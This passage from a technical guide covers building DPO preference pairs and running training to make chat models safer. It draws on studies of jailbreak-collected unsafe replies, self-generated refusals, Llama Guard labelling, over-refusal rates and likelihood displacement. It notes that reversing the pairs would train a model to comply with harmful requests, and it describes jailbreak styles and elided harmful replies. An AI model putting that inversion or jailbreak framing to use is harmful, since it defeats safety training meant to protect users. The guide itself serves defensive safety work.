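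The safe-completion model's safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the refusal-trained model's. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice a 2. Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy provide a more independent check. On 2,000 requests about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

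GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, an earlier refusal-trained model, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the matched pair is better evidence for the method.

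A DPO developer could use the same ranking by preferring a limited answer over both a harmful reply and a bare refusal. OpenAI's results don't show how well that would work. A preference pair records which reply is better but not by how much, so the standard loss treats a rejected reply that leaks a small harmful detail the same as one that gives complete instructions.

### From a policy to a specification

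A rule such as "do not assist with cyberattacks" leaves unclear whether a reply may explain how ransomware works. The developer therefore needs a specification for each hazard category that lists the details a reply must leave out, the help it should offer and the related requests the model should answer in full. People who write safe replies can follow the same specification as models that generate their own, as in Li and colleagues' approach.

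OpenAI's revised policy on illicit activity shows how to decide what a safe reply can include. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It is now "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the reply would make harmful action materially easier. Reviewers consider whether the reply gives step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or help with ideas. The model can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, for example, but no usable method. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

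A specification for dual-use requests shouldn't depend on how the request is phrased. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave full calculations when the request read like a technical exercise and refused when the same question began "Tell me how to". In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, GPT-5 answers the technical version by withholding the figures, pointing to safety standards and certified firing systems, and offering to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A developer can test a specification by writing the same request in several ways and checking that the permitted detail stays the same unless the user reveals an intent to harm.

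Crisis requests need a different kind of help. Someone who asks about a dangerous dose of medicine may be thinking of suicide. A bare refusal could leave that person without help, and an explanation that treats the request as wrongdoing could make things worse. OpenAI's design comes closest to addressing this in its helpfulness score, which gives replies credit for supporting the user's underlying well-being. For a crisis, a specification should give concrete steps, such as asking about immediate danger and directing the person to urgent help, and clinicians should review the wording.

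The following specification is an illustration and not any company's policy.

| | Malicious code | Explosives and fireworks | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample request | Write a program that locks an office's files for ransom | Work out the wiring to set off a firework from a distance | A user in despair asks which medicines are most dangerous |
| Safe reply | Specific reason, then redirection | Limited answer, or refusal if the user intends harm | Support and redirection to urgent help |
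| Never include | Working code, ways to spread it or avoid detection | Formulas, quantities, circuit values, troubleshooting | Methods, doses, comparisons of danger |
| Always include | The harm to victims and one relevant defensive task | What the reply omits and a lawful source of help | Concern for the person, a question about immediate danger, emergency and crisis contacts |
| Answer in full | How to restore files from a backup | How to watch a public display safely | How to support a friend who is struggling |
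| Example | "Locking people out of their files for money is extortion, so I won't write this. I can help you plan a backup test." | "Use a certified firing system and follow its manual, with a licensed operator in charge. I'm leaving out wiring values, which the manufacturer can provide for your equipment." | "I'm so sorry you're in this much pain. I won't compare medicines, but I want you to be safe. Have you taken anything, or might you soon? If so, call emergency services now. Otherwise, please call a crisis line or ask someone you trust to stay with you." |

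Two reviewers can apply the table separately to the same draft replies and rewrite any entry they disagree on. The specification also needs a rule for a request that fits two categories. For example, if someone in despair asks how to make an explosive, the crisis column should determine the form of the reply, and the prohibitions in both columns should apply.

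## Building the preference pairs

Once the specification is written, the developer needs harmful requests in every category, a safe and a harmful reply to each, and harmless requests whose preferred reply is a helpful answer. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this work for the Egida dataset. The researchers built Egida at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center to make existing chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise or frame a harmful request so that a model answers it.

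### Collecting and dividing the requests

The Egida team took 2,949 harmful questions and instructions from nine public datasets and reviewed them by hand. They labelled each request with one or more of 27 topics, such as fraud, drugs and terrorism, then grouped the topics into nine broader categories because some had too few requests to analyze. Topics with few requests are also a problem for training, because ten pairs among thousands have almost no influence on the average loss.

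Public collections of harmful requests often contain entries copied from other collections. StrongREJECT, one of the nine sources, includes requests from two of the others, AdvBench and MaliciousInstructions. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues removed duplicates with MinHash, which reduces each text to a short numerical signature so that a program can quickly find texts with largely the same wording. MinHash usually misses paraphrases, such as "lock an office's files for ransom" and "encrypt a company's documents and demand payment", because they share hardly any words. Finding these takes a comparison by meaning or a human reader.

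Overlap is most harmful between training and test data. Egida contains 520 requests from AdvBench and 307 from HarmBench, both of which researchers commonly use as safety tests. A developer who trains on such a collection can't treat a good AdvBench score as evidence that the model will respond safely to new requests.

Holding out whole categories gives a harder test than a random split, which would leave close variants of the same request on both sides. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes and health for testing, and trained on the other six. They also used 11 of their 20 jailbreak styles for training and the other 9 for testing. The styles are not fully separate, since two training styles and one test style are variants of the same attack, ReNeLLM.

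Some requests have several labels. A question about selling stolen medicines online, for example, could count as health, non-violent crime and cybercrime. The safest choice is to put any request with a held-out label in the test set. Holding out a category such as weapons also means that the resulting model has trained on no pairs about it. A developer can measure how well the training carries over to the held-out categories and then train the release model on every category, but the earlier test result is only an estimate for that final model.

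### Harmful replies from a model that refuses

The most relevant harmful replies come from the model being trained, because DPO then lowers the probability of text the model might write. But a model with some safety training refuses most plain harmful requests. For example, the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models in the Egida experiments had already been through DPO at Meta and Alibaba.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues combined harmful requests with jailbreak styles, which expanded their collection to 61,830 prompts. They ran each of four models on the training portion and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe reply, which produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. Each pair includes the jailbreak prompt as well as the reply, so the model trains on the disguised request that caused the failure.

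The most effective jailbreak styles differed between models, even within the same family, so pairs collected from one model may miss the weaknesses of another. The method also yields fewer pairs as the model gets safer.

Dispreferred replies can also come from an earlier version of the model that has had less safety training. Li and colleagues, who trained Bilibili's small chat model, used the SFT model's replies this way. This works only if the SFT model complied with the request. If it refused, both replies in the pair are refusals, and DPO trains the model against an acceptable one.

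A developer can also take harmful replies from a different model or a published dataset. These are easy to obtain, but the model being trained might never write them, so making them less likely may do little to prevent the harmful replies it would write. Whatever the source, the developer needs to restrict access to the finished file, because swapping the two replies in each record turns it into data for training a model to comply with harmful requests.

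### Who should write the safe replies

In their July 2026 report, Li and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining the preferred reply. They could take a refusal from a human-written collection, or use a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to make the SFT model refuse and save its reply. They chose the model's own refusals.

They did this because the human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They report that training the model toward such unfamiliar text made it refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities learned earlier. Self-generated refusals taught the model to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects.

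They give no figures for this comparison, and the replies in their example pair differ in content as well as authorship, so content may also explain the result. Both replies respond to a question about how to create a computer virus. The human-written one contains an apology, a statement that the question can't be answered for now and an invitation to ask another. The self-generated one restates the request, explains the damage a virus does and suggests antivirus software and backups. Stock refusals also increased over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiments, so specific refusals written by people might have worked better than the ones in Bilibili's collection.

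The full recipe used more than 100,000 preference pairs covering safety, writing and instruction following, but the report does not give the number of safety pairs. A reward model scored sampled replies for the writing pairs, and people constructed and annotated the instruction-following pairs. Training ran for one epoch, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ that declined along a cosine curve. After DPO, the model's average score on knowledge, writing, reasoning and similar tasks rose slightly, from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3, but the published scores do not include a safety category.

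### The experiments in *More is Less*

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) provides the numbers that the Bilibili report lacks. The study used six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then three epochs of DPO with β = 0.1. Every DPO run used the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and only the replies changed between runs.

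In the self-generated condition, the target model wrote several replies to each request, and a reward model picked the best as preferred and the worst as dispreferred. Two other conditions selected pairs the same way from a wider pool of replies, written either by all six models or by eleven that included GPT-4o and four larger open models. Three conditions paired replies by source, with the target model's own reply always dispreferred and the preferred reply coming from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the replies that people had preferred in SafeRLHF. The original human-labelled pairs served as a baseline.

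The table gives the attack success rates on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Self-generated | Eleven-model pool | Six-model pool | Original pairs | GPT-4o over own | Larger model over own | Human-preferred over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 39% | 22% | 53% | 47% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% | 26% | 27% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
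| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 17% | 25% | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27% | 30% | 45% | 35% | 66% | 69% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 39% | 40% | 41% | 66% | 68% | 68% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for every model. With 100 requests, some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen-2-7B, but the gap between self-generated pairs and direct pairing is far too large to be due to chance. Self-generated pairs also did best with a second set of 10,000 prompts, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. But when the researchers trained on general-purpose requests, the source of the replies made little difference on general benchmarks.

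Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the model learning shortcuts. When GPT-4o wrote every preferred reply and the target model wrote every dispreferred one, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier could also separate the two sets of replies with almost no overlap. The model could therefore lower the loss by picking up features of GPT-4o's writing without learning what makes a reply safe. When the target model wrote both replies, they had the same style and the loss fell slowly.

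A theoretical result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain why a difference in style matters so much. Let p_w and p_l be the distributions from which the preferred and dispreferred replies to a request come. If the two replies are drawn independently and the model can represent any distribution, the model that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ (p_w(y | x) / p_l(y | x))^(1/β) × π_ref(y | x)

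Setting β = 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power. If a reply is twice as common on the preferred side as on the dispreferred side, this multiplies its likelihood relative to a reply equally common on both sides by 1,024. The formula amplifies any feature that occurs mostly on one side, whether it concerns safety or style.

It is unclear which features the models picked up. Wang and colleagues tried three corrections on pairs of human-preferred and self-generated replies, which had an attack success rate of 51% uncorrected. Matching the replies' average lengths gave 49%, removing formatting artifacts gave 60%, and matching the replies' relevance to the request gave 53%. They also found that pairs can be too hard to separate. Attack success rates were lowest at moderate separability, where the replies differed enough to carry a clear safety signal.

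Direct pairing labels the target model's reply as worse without checking it, a more basic problem that the shortcut explanation omits. All six models had already gone through safety SFT, so some of those replies were presumably refusals, and DPO then trained the models against them. The pooled conditions are a fairer comparison with the self-generated pairs because a reward model labeled both. Averaged over the six models, the attack success rate was 14% with self-generated pairs, 22% with the eleven-model pool and 28% with the six-model pool, compared with 54% to 57% with direct pairing. Much of the gap may therefore come from unchecked labels rather than the source of the text.

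The comparison also depends on how attack success is measured. The GPT-4o judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues also report a keyword measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. On that measure, the eleven-model pool beat self-generated pairs for five models and tied for the sixth. After training on self-generated pairs, Mistral-7B-v0.3 had an attack success rate of 68% by keywords but only 3% by GPT-4o's ratings, with an average harmfulness score of 1.3. Most of its replies without a stock refusal phrase were evidently harmless, so the GPT-4o measure is more informative here.

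The Egida results also suggest that careful checking can make mixed sources work. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues got their safe replies by giving the plain requests to two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, and instructing them to answer as harmlessly as possible. They preferred Mistral's more elaborate replies to Phi's short refusals. A classifier filtered out unsafe replies, and the researchers reviewed the rest. They used the same safe reply for every jailbreak version of a request. The pairs therefore set another model's text against the target model's own, much like the direct pairings that failed in *More is Less*, yet attack success rates fell by 10% to 30%. The two studies started from different models, and the Egida study did not try self-generated safe replies, which might have worked even better.

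On balance, a developer should start with safe replies generated by the model itself and check them against the specification. If the model can't write an adequate reply, a person can edit its draft, which keeps most of the wording close to what the model is likely to generate.

### Labels for safety and helpfulness

The prompts in *More is Less* come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from researchers at Peking University. Its replies were generated by several models derived from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The original project used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and then sought high reward while limiting cost.

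Separate labels for helpfulness and safety are useful because the two can conflict. A complete ransomware program is more helpful to the person who asked for it than a refusal, but the refusal is safer. If a developer trains on the helpfulness label, DPO will make the ransomware more likely. If annotators give only a single overall preference, some may favor helpfulness and others safety, and the label won't show which they chose.

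In each pair, the preferred reply must be safe by itself and the dispreferred reply unsafe. A label for which reply is safer doesn't guarantee this. If both replies explain how to build a bomb and one leaves out a step, that one is safer, but the developer shouldn't train the model to give it. Some versions of DPO use labels for whether each reply is safe to reorder the replies within pairs.

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, filtered PKU-SafeRLHF to obtain preference pairs for Falcon 11B, an open model from Abu Dhabi. Training on preferences raised the model's average safety score from 57.64% to 99.90% but reduced its general abilities, particularly in mathematics. The scores came from Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe.

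Llama Guard 3 also did the checking for Egida, so its reliability matters. Five of the Egida researchers labelled 1,000 replies from ten models as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three of them labelling each reply. When they left out the uncertain cases, the classifier agreed with a person 77.67% of the time. This is somewhat less often than people agreed with each other. All three gave the same label to 726 replies and two of the three did so for another 247, so two of a reply's labellers chosen at random agreed about 81% of the time, even with uncertain cases included. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe the classifier's result as better than the 75.48% agreement among the three people, but agreement among three is harder to reach than agreement between two.

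Agreement was weakest on misinformation and stronger on topics such as weapons and cybercrime. A developer with limited review time should focus on the weaker categories and on any pair where the classifier and the specification seem to disagree. Using a different judge for the final test than for approving the training data also helps. Llama Guard 3 both approved Egida's safe replies and scored the trained models, so any systematic mistake it makes could appear in the training data and go unnoticed in the results.

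### Harmless requests and two complete records

If the preferred reply in every pair is a refusal, nothing in the data trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested the effect with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. After training on close to 4,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of these requests. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate stayed fairly stable at first, but with 50,000 pairs the model refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of a harder subset. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate hardly changed even with 100,000 pairs. These rates come from keyword matching, which can overstate refusals.

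Despite this, the Egida study recommends against mixing in harmless data. The researchers replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their pairs with general preference data, and the resulting models were always less robust to attacks than models trained on safety pairs alone, even when both were trained on the same number of safety pairs. But the added requests weren't chosen to resemble the harmful ones, and attack success doesn't show whether the added data reduced over-refusal. The result is a reason to keep the harmless portion small and relevant, and to measure both attack success and over-refusal when choosing its size.

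For a harmless request, the preferred reply is a helpful answer and the dispreferred reply is a refusal. The developer can get the refusal by instructing the model to decline. These pairs also make the model less likely to learn to favor any reply that opens with "I can't", because such openings now appear in both preferred and dispreferred replies.

The following records illustrate such a pair of requests. The harmful reply is shortened here, while the stored record would contain the whole program.

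| Field | Harmful request | Similar harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Category and split | Malicious code, training | Harmless counterpart to malicious code, training |
| Group | Office encryption 14 | Office encryption 14 |
| Request | Write a program that encrypts every file on an office network and demands a ransom. | How do I encrypt our office's backup folder before we upload it? |
| Preferred reply | "Locking an office's files for ransom is extortion, and it can cut people off from records they depend on. I won't write this program. If you look after the network, I can help you check that your backups would survive such an attack." | "On Linux or macOS, you can use tar and the free tool age. Run `age-keygen -o key.txt` and copy the public key it prints. Run `tar czf backup.tar.gz backup`, then `age -r PUBLIC_KEY -o backup.tar.gz.age backup.tar.gz`, with your key in place of PUBLIC_KEY.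 Upload the .age file and store key.txt somewhere else, because you need it to restore anything." |
| Source of preferred reply | Model in training, instructed to follow the specification | Model in training, no special instruction |
| Dispreferred reply | "Sure. This program opens each shared folder, encrypts the files and leaves a payment note: [working code]" | "I can't help with encrypting files on an office network." |
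| Source of dispreferred reply | Model in training, under a jailbreak | Model in training, instructed to refuse |
| Safety labels | Preferred: safe. Dispreferred: unsafe. | Both safe; the preferred reply is helpful. |
| Checks | Classifier and one reviewer | Classifier and one reviewer, who ran the commands |

DPO uses only the request and the two replies. The other fields let the developer trace errors, and the group field keeps both requests together in either the training data or the test data. The stored request leaves out the special instructions, as OpenAI did with its policy in the safe-completion examples. This record also leaves out the jailbreak and pairs the harmful reply with the plain request, but a second record could keep the disguised wording, as Egida does.

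### How many pairs, and which ones teach most

Safety training can work with a modest number of pairs. In the Egida experiments, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, although Qwen-2.5-7B kept improving steadily with more. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B after only 1,000 pairs, so model family mattered more than size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that their largest main training runs would cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones at cloud prices. These estimates exclude the work of collecting and checking the pairs.

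A set of 2,000 pairs can contain less distinct material than its size suggests, since one request may appear under several jailbreaks with the same safe reply. But variety had less effect than expected. When the researchers trained on one to six categories, or one to twelve attack styles, more variety sometimes helped but not significantly. The number of pairs had a stronger effect, though more pairs also increased over-refusal in some models. A sensible approach is to train on sets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pairs and stop adding when attack success levels off or the model starts refusing more harmless requests.

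If there is only enough money to improve one reply in each pair, general-purpose experiments suggest improving the preferred one. Pan and colleagues scored five replies to each request with a reward model, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of them. On the UltraFeedback dataset, when they always used the worst reply as the dispreferred one, raising the preferred reply from low quality to the best increased the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always used the best reply as the preferred one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever reply they paired it with.

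These tests did not measure safety, and the result doesn't mean any text will work as the harmful reply. Pan and colleagues also show that if the dispreferred replies are fresh, unfiltered samples from the model, DPO with a small β behaves almost like SFT on the preferred replies, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A developer who wants to train specifically against harmful help therefore has to select samples that contain it.

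The choice of requests matters as well. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a way to find informative requests before paying people to label them. The model writes several replies to a request, and a reward model gives each reply i a score r_i. The preference variance is the average, over all pairs of replies, of

(σ(r_i − r_j) − 0.5)²

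Two replies whose scores differ by 0.2 give a variance of about 0.002, while a difference of 4 gives about 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25. A request for how to hack a computer, for example, has high variance because the replies can range from refusals to harmful instructions. When the pairs come from the current model, a request with low variance can provably produce only a small DPO gradient. High variance allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

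In the main test of this idea, Llama-3.1-8B won 37.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons after training on the 10% of UltraFeedback requests with the highest variance. Training on the full dataset reached 36.5% at best. The difference is small, but the higher score required only a tenth of the labelled data. As in the study of reply quality, the benchmarks measured general chat quality, not safety.

For safety pairs, variance in the reply scores helps the developer find requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. But if the model always complies with a harmful request, its replies may have nearly equal scores, and the low variance would suggest dropping one of the requests the model most needs training on. The developer should keep such requests and get the missing safe reply by instructing the model to refuse.

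## Running the training and keeping the safe reply likely

Once the preference pairs are ready, the developer runs SFT, saves a frozen copy of the result as the reference model and trains another copy on the pairs. The DPO loss usually falls as expected, but the model can still end up less safe than before. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues found that training meant only to teach refusals cut a chat model's refusal rate by more than half. The developer therefore needs to use cautious settings and log the safe reply's probability during training.

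Until recently, a developer could have OpenAI run the training, since it offered DPO for GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. In its guide to DPO fine-tuning, OpenAI recommends the method for summaries and for the tone of chat messages, and doesn't list safety among its best uses. The company is now winding down its fine-tuning platform. New users can't join, existing users can start training jobs for the coming months, and finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. A developer who starts now will probably need an open-weight model and hardware to train it on.

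### SFT and the reference model

SFT comes first because DPO works best on replies that the model can already write. If the model rarely produces anything like the safe reply, DPO can make the harmful reply less likely without making a good alternative likely. OpenAI advises running SFT on some of the preferred replies and then starting DPO from that model. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis that found that DPO depends strongly on its SFT starting point and favors reducing the probability of the dispreferred reply.

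The developer should test the SFT model before starting DPO, because it may already be safe enough. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model safer with DPO. None stopped it from complying with harmful requests. Dedicated safety SFT did, and the 95% confidence interval for its safety rate on 218 held-out items had a lower bound of 94.1%. Menezes and colleagues also varied the share of general examples in the safety SFT data from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal didn't fall steadily as the share grew, and the trend changed direction at 40–50%. These results show that DPO can't be relied on to repair a model that complies with harmful requests, but one small model isn't enough to show that SFT is generally better.

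The reference model's log-probabilities for the stored replies never change, so the training program can calculate them once and unload that model to save memory. If the average loss doesn't start at 0.693, the program is usually using the wrong reference model or formatting the text differently for the two models.

SFT, DPO and the finished product should all use the same chat template, the fixed text that marks where the request ends and the reply begins. When Menezes and colleagues tried their model with templates it had never seen, the average probability of the tokens it wrote fell from 0.66 to 0.35. With one of these templates, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo. They used only four questions and an early version of the model, but the replies were so far off that the danger of changing templates is clear.

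### Settings for the run

A β of 0.1 is a sensible starting value. Razin and colleagues used it, as did several studies of refusal training. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found that the quality of a Llama model's replies collapsed at 0.01. OpenAI describes a larger β as more conservative, but Kruzhilov showed that β also scales the gradient. The developer should therefore choose a learning rate before comparing values of β.

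The learning rate sets the size of each update, and a falling loss is a poor guide to choosing it. Razin and colleagues tried five values from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and kept the largest that lowered the loss after one epoch. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate at which their models lost so many refusals. For a chat model that already works well, 5 × 10⁻⁷ or the 1 × 10⁻⁶ that Li and colleagues used at Bilibili is a safer starting point. A lower rate doesn't fully prevent displacement, which also appeared in other experiments by Razin and colleagues at rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

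One epoch, a single pass through the pairs, is usually enough. Safety pairs have no finite best margin, so further passes keep widening margins that are already large. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also trained for one epoch, on 62,600 general preference pairs in one of their two datasets. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 128 updates and checked the model every 50 updates. A safety run with 2,000 pairs and 32 pairs per update has only 63 updates per epoch, so the developer should check the model about every ten updates and finish raising the learning rate within about the first five.

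The developer must also choose between updating all the model's parameters and using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weight matrices. For each one, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching off the additions also restores the reference model, so the program doesn't need a second copy. This works only if the developer has first merged any LoRA changes from SFT into the main weights. Otherwise, switching everything off restores the model from before SFT.

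The main argument for LoRA is that it saves memory, since full updates require gradients and optimizer values for every parameter. Full updates can change the model in more ways, which helps if a LoRA run can't reach the safety target. LoRA doesn't prevent drift, because a low-rank change can still be large. Menezes and colleagues used full updates for general SFT and LoRA for safety SFT, but they didn't compare the two on the same data.

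### What to log

The developer should record the log-probabilities of the safe and harmful replies separately, along with the margin, the pair accuracy and a set of sampled replies, all using pairs and requests that aren't in the training data. Training software usually defines pair accuracy as the share of pairs with a positive margin, so a pair can count as correct while the harmful reply is still more likely. It therefore also helps to record how often the safe reply is the more likely of the two.

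The following invented log compares a healthy run with one that shows likelihood displacement. Both runs start from the same SFT model and use β = 0.1. The log-probabilities are averages, and the last column shows how many of 100 sampled replies to harmful requests were safe.

| Run | Update | Safe reply | Harmful reply | Margin | Pair accuracy | Safe samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | −25 | −30 | 0 | – | 70 |
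| Healthy | 20 | −24 | −39 | 1.0 | 90% | 82 |
| Healthy | 40 | −23 | −53 | 2.5 | 97% | 92 |
| Healthy | 60 | −23 | −63 | 3.5 | 99% | 95 |
| Displaced | 20 | −29 | −44 | 1.0 | 90% | 68 |
| Displaced | 40 | −41 | −71 | 2.5 | 97% | 52 |
| Displaced | 60 | −58 | −98 | 3.5 | 99% | 35 |

The margin and the pair accuracy are the same in both runs. At update 20 of the displaced run, the drop of two safe samples could easily be due to chance, but the safe reply has already become about 55 times less likely. By update 40, the problem is also clear in the samples. The developer should then stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and find out which pairs are responsible before training again.

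Sampling also reveals training runs that don't change the model's replies. In one of the Manacá attempts, the training metric reached a perfect 1.0 while the replies stayed the same. Menezes and colleagues call this metric the reward margin, but it is more likely the pair accuracy, because a margin has no highest value.

A falling log-probability for the safe reply is a reason to read the model's samples, but it doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, because the model may have moved to other good refusals. Shi and colleagues found that, in general chat, the best models neither gave preferred replies the highest likelihood nor had the widest likelihood gap between preferred and dispreferred replies. Slightly lower likelihoods went with more varied and better-rated text, up to a point.

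Shi and colleagues suggest two measurements for finding that point. One is the entropy of the ten likeliest next tokens, which is high when the ten have similar probabilities. In their DPO runs it rose at first and then began to fall, often at about the time the replies got worse. They interpret the fall as a sign that tokens from the preferred replies have become too unlikely and that others have taken their place. The other measurement is the total probability of those ten tokens. When it drops, the text becomes more random. Both take little compute to record, but Shi and colleagues tested them on general chat quality, as scored by a reward model. For safety training, the developer should use the sampled replies to decide when to stop, and keep the checkpoint at which safe replies have stopped increasing and refusals of harmless requests haven't yet begun to rise.

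### Displacement with one-word replies

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred replies while the training loss improves. They call it benign if the replies that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those replies are much worse. Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long replies, the number of training examples or the SFT stage. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single request with one-token replies.

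Each request contained a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it. After a short SFT stage, the model received 100 DPO updates on a single request. The researchers repeated this with ten randomly chosen requests for each pair of words and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Notable gains in probability |
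|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

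When the two words had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to different spellings of the preferred word, such as one with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite. Displacement also occurred without the SFT stage and with IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed gap between the replies.

These are the largest falls between any two points in a run, and the detailed results are less alarming. In the OLMo-1B runs with "No" preferred over "Never", "Yes" gained 0.40 on average during the first five updates, but forms of "no" had replaced it by update 100. In the other two cases with words of similar meaning, the preferred word itself had gained more than 0.8 by the end. A model can therefore get worse and then recover, which is another reason to look at samples from several checkpoints.

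### Why similar replies cause it

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in its vocabulary also has a list of numbers, its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of their matching numbers), and a higher score means a higher probability. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's. If the two unembeddings are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what they have in common, including their negative meaning.

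Suppose each unembedding has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, −1). One step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, "No" by −0.2 and "Yes" by +0.2. The loss falls because the score of "No" has risen relative to "Never", but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

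This toy example leaves the unembeddings fixed, but real training changes them too. In the full analysis, some terms raise the preferred token's probability, and displacement occurs when the terms due to similarity outweigh them. In all six cases in the table, Razin and colleagues found that the larger part of the difference was at right angles to the preferred token's own unembedding, so tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings can gain substantial probability.

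For longer replies, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score summarizes their effect. Let S be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the safe reply, and H the same sum for the harmful reply. Then

CHES = S · H − S · S

where the dot stands for the inner product. The first term measures how far the two replies point in the same direction inside the model. The second subtracts the safe reply's inner product with itself. If S is (2, 1), an H of (3, 1) gives 7 − 5 = 2, while an H of (1, 1) gives 3 − 5 = −2. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred reply's log-probability.

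In the theory, each product of two hidden embeddings has a coefficient that can be positive or negative. On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested. CHES simplifies the theory by setting them all to one, and it still predicted displacement well. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the preferred replies always lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and they became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone predicted displacement.

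Calculating CHES takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training. But the sums grow with reply length, so a long dispreferred reply tends to raise the score. A complete ransomware program is far longer than a refusal, so the plain score could flag a pair that contrasts the two, which is the kind of pair the developer wants. For safety data, Razin and colleagues use a version that divides each sum by the number of tokens in its reply.

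### Refusal training that taught compliance

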